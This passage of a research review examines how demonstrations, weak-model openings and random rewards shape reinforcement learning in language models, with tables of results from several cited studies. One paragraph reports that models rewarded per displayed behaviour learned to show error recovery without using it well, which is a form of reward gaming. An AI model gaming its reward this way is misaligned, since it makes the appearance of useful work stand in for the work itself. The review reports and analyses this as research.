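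Countdown and Sudoku reward trying one possibility after another, so backtracking might be unusually important there. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, looked for useful behaviours in models that search the web. By comparing successful and failed searches, they arrived at four: checking information against several sources, judging which sources are authoritative, changing the search when it isn't working, and recovering from errors. They primed a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on examples from a stronger model, then trained it on reward. These are its average scores on three tests:

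| Priming examples | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Correct answers, whatever the behaviour | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviours, whatever the answer | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviours, correct answers only | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | 9.3 | 23.5 |

The model scored two points lower after priming on wrong answers, but the difference disappeared after reward training. A score taken right after copying can therefore underestimate how useful a demonstration will be for later exploration.

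The advantage of choosing examples by behaviour is less clear. Examples with all four behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for examples chosen only for correct answers, so the model may have benefited from learning to search for longer, regardless of what it did at each step.

Jin and colleagues also tried replacing the demonstrations with a bonus of 0.1 for each of the four behaviours the model showed. Error recovery appeared in 87% of attempts, up from 11% with the ordinary reward, but the model did worse on GAIA, one of the three tests. It had evidently learned to show the behaviours without using them well. Rewarding correct answers avoids this problem because showing a behaviour earns nothing unless the answer is right.

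### Unhelpful openings that still help

The strongest evidence for disturbance comes from *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (August 2026), in which Shen, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used bad demonstrations. They trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. In a fifth of cases, the model had to continue from an opening written by a much smaller model of a different family, either Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B.

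They were trying to fix a side effect of reward training. As a model learns which approaches work, it becomes more certain of its next word, and its attempts at a problem grow more alike. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{w}\pi(w)\log\pi(w)$$

where π(w) is the probability of each possible next token w. If the model is split evenly between two tokens, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, H is only 0.06. A model with low entropy may get the right answer more often on its first attempt, yet solve fewer problems in 128 attempts because it has stopped trying alternatives.

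An opening in another model's style makes the target model's next few steps less predictable, so it may try continuations it would normally neglect. Reward then strengthens the ones that work. Shen and colleagues cut off each opening where the target model's entropy dropped most sharply from one step to the next, so that the model took over before its steps became predictable again. Cutting at a random step worked almost as well.

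The table gives averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the target models. The model had no openings to continue from at test time.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| Reward only | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| With openings by Gemma-2-2B | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| With openings by Llama-3.2-1B | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| With openings by Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.9% | 67.2% |
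| With openings by Qwen2.5-7B itself | 38.1% | 68.8% |

Gemma's openings restored about two thirds of the range the model lost through reward training. They didn't take the model beyond its original range, since the untrained model still solved the most problems in 128 attempts.

Shen and colleagues had another model judge 200 openings from each source. Most of the openings by Gemma and Llama gave no real guidance or were wrong and misleading. The Qwen openings were mathematically better but helped less. Shen and colleagues conclude that an opening helps because it is unfamiliar, regardless of its quality.

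The results support the weaker conclusion that bad openings can clearly help, but that unfamiliarity may not be the only reason. Gemma's openings were better than Llama's and also produced the larger gain, so quality may matter too. Qwen2.5-7B's own openings did almost as well as Llama's, even though they should have been the most familiar.

With the openings, Shen and colleagues also found fewer groups of attempts that were all right or all wrong, so training produced a useful signal more often. A misleading opening might make the model sometimes fail on a problem it would otherwise always solve. The mix of right and wrong attempts would give GRPO a signal even if the opening contained no useful idea and led to no new approach.

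### A missing control for expert openings

POPE compared expert openings only with no openings, so some of the improvement could have come from the interruption rather than the expert's mathematics. A fairer comparison would include openings of the same length by a weak model and by the model in training. An expert's opening to a different problem would be a harsher test. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that models shown a worked example that merely resembles the question sometimes copy its steps and even its conclusion.

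Disturbance probably can't explain all of POPE's success. POPE trained on problems the model had failed 128 times, so the model first had to find a reward, and a misleading opening seems unlikely to help with that. Shen and colleagues used easier problems, and late in training almost all of them had at least one correct attempt. Directly encouraging less predictable text also failed on POPE's hard problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly treats entropy as a way to stabilise training but not as a replacement for an informative reward.

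### When random rewards work too

Shen and colleagues trained only Qwen models, which is a problem because some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

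Shao and colleagues trace this to a limit on how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one update. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, but one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Updates that should cancel out on average may then favour what the model already tends to do. One such habit in this Qwen model was working through problems by writing code, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Under random and other uninformative rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to about 90% or more.

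*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers memorization as another explanation. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for a Llama model. Many of the problems were evidently in Qwen's training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that uninformative rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorized answers.

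Memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated problems and saved copies of an OLMo model from different points in its original training. They trained two copies on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy wrote the attempts, the later copy's score rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs, while the earlier copy never finished above 9.5%. That best run was exceptional, since the later copy gained only 4.5 points on average. But the difference between the copies suggests that some models are close enough to showing an ability that training with random rewards can bring it out.

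Mao and colleagues came close to testing disturbance alone in another experiment, where they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept the random rewards. This noise helped only when the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With that instruction, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs.

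The debate over why random rewards work is still open, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). It matters more for some studies of demonstrations than for others. Gandhi and colleagues' main results are for Llama, and their Countdown problems used random numbers, so Qwen's peculiarities or memorised answers can't easily explain them. Cai and colleagues' results on backtracking also hold for Llama. Jin and colleagues also found that priming helped a Llama model, but they compared right and wrong answers only in Qwen.

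The result from Shen and colleagues is the most open to doubt. Both sides of their comparison used Qwen, so any gain that Qwen gets from every kind of reward training should largely cancel out. But a model that improves under random rewards may also be unusually good at making use of a bad opening.

### Answers, behaviours and disturbance

For language models that first copy demonstrations and then learn from reward, the sub-behaviours are most likely what guides exploration. Removing them from the demonstrations left Llama at about 30% on Countdown, while making the answers wrong did not lower its score. Priming roughly doubled Llama's score. The sub-behaviours need not come from an expert. *SkillFactory* (2025) trains a model on material based on its own output, a method called self-distillation, and reports more verification and retrying afterwards.

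A stronger objection is that text that looks like checking may not be checking. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against reading a model's written steps as a record of thought. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on reasoning in which some sentences had a tenth of their words shuffled. These models kept nearly all their accuracy, though none of the reasoning they wrote passed verification. The paper adds that useful reasoning could still have happened inside the model.

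The objection weakens the priming experiments' evidence about verification more than their evidence about backtracking. Backtracking has a practical effect whatever happens inside the model, because it lets the model try several combinations before answering. Verification could be tested by priming a model on false checks, such as a remark that 280 is too low when it is too high. If this worked as well as priming on true checks, the model would be learning what checks look like rather than how to use them to catch errors.

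The correct answer matters less here partly because fine-tuning ignores reward, so it doesn't directly distinguish successful examples from failed ones. R2D3, by contrast, learned from the rewards in its recorded demonstrations, and it may have failed at Throw Across at first because too few of them were successful. So an expert's success can be essential for an agent that learns values from demonstrations, even if it is almost irrelevant for a model that copies them first.

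Disturbance seems to have a smaller effect than priming, about three percentage points at pass@128 in Shen and colleagues' best case, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. It also seems that disturbance can only bring out what a model can already do, while priming can give it a behaviour it rarely shows. If so, openings by weak models should help Llama little on Countdown, because Llama has hardly any backtracking to bring out.
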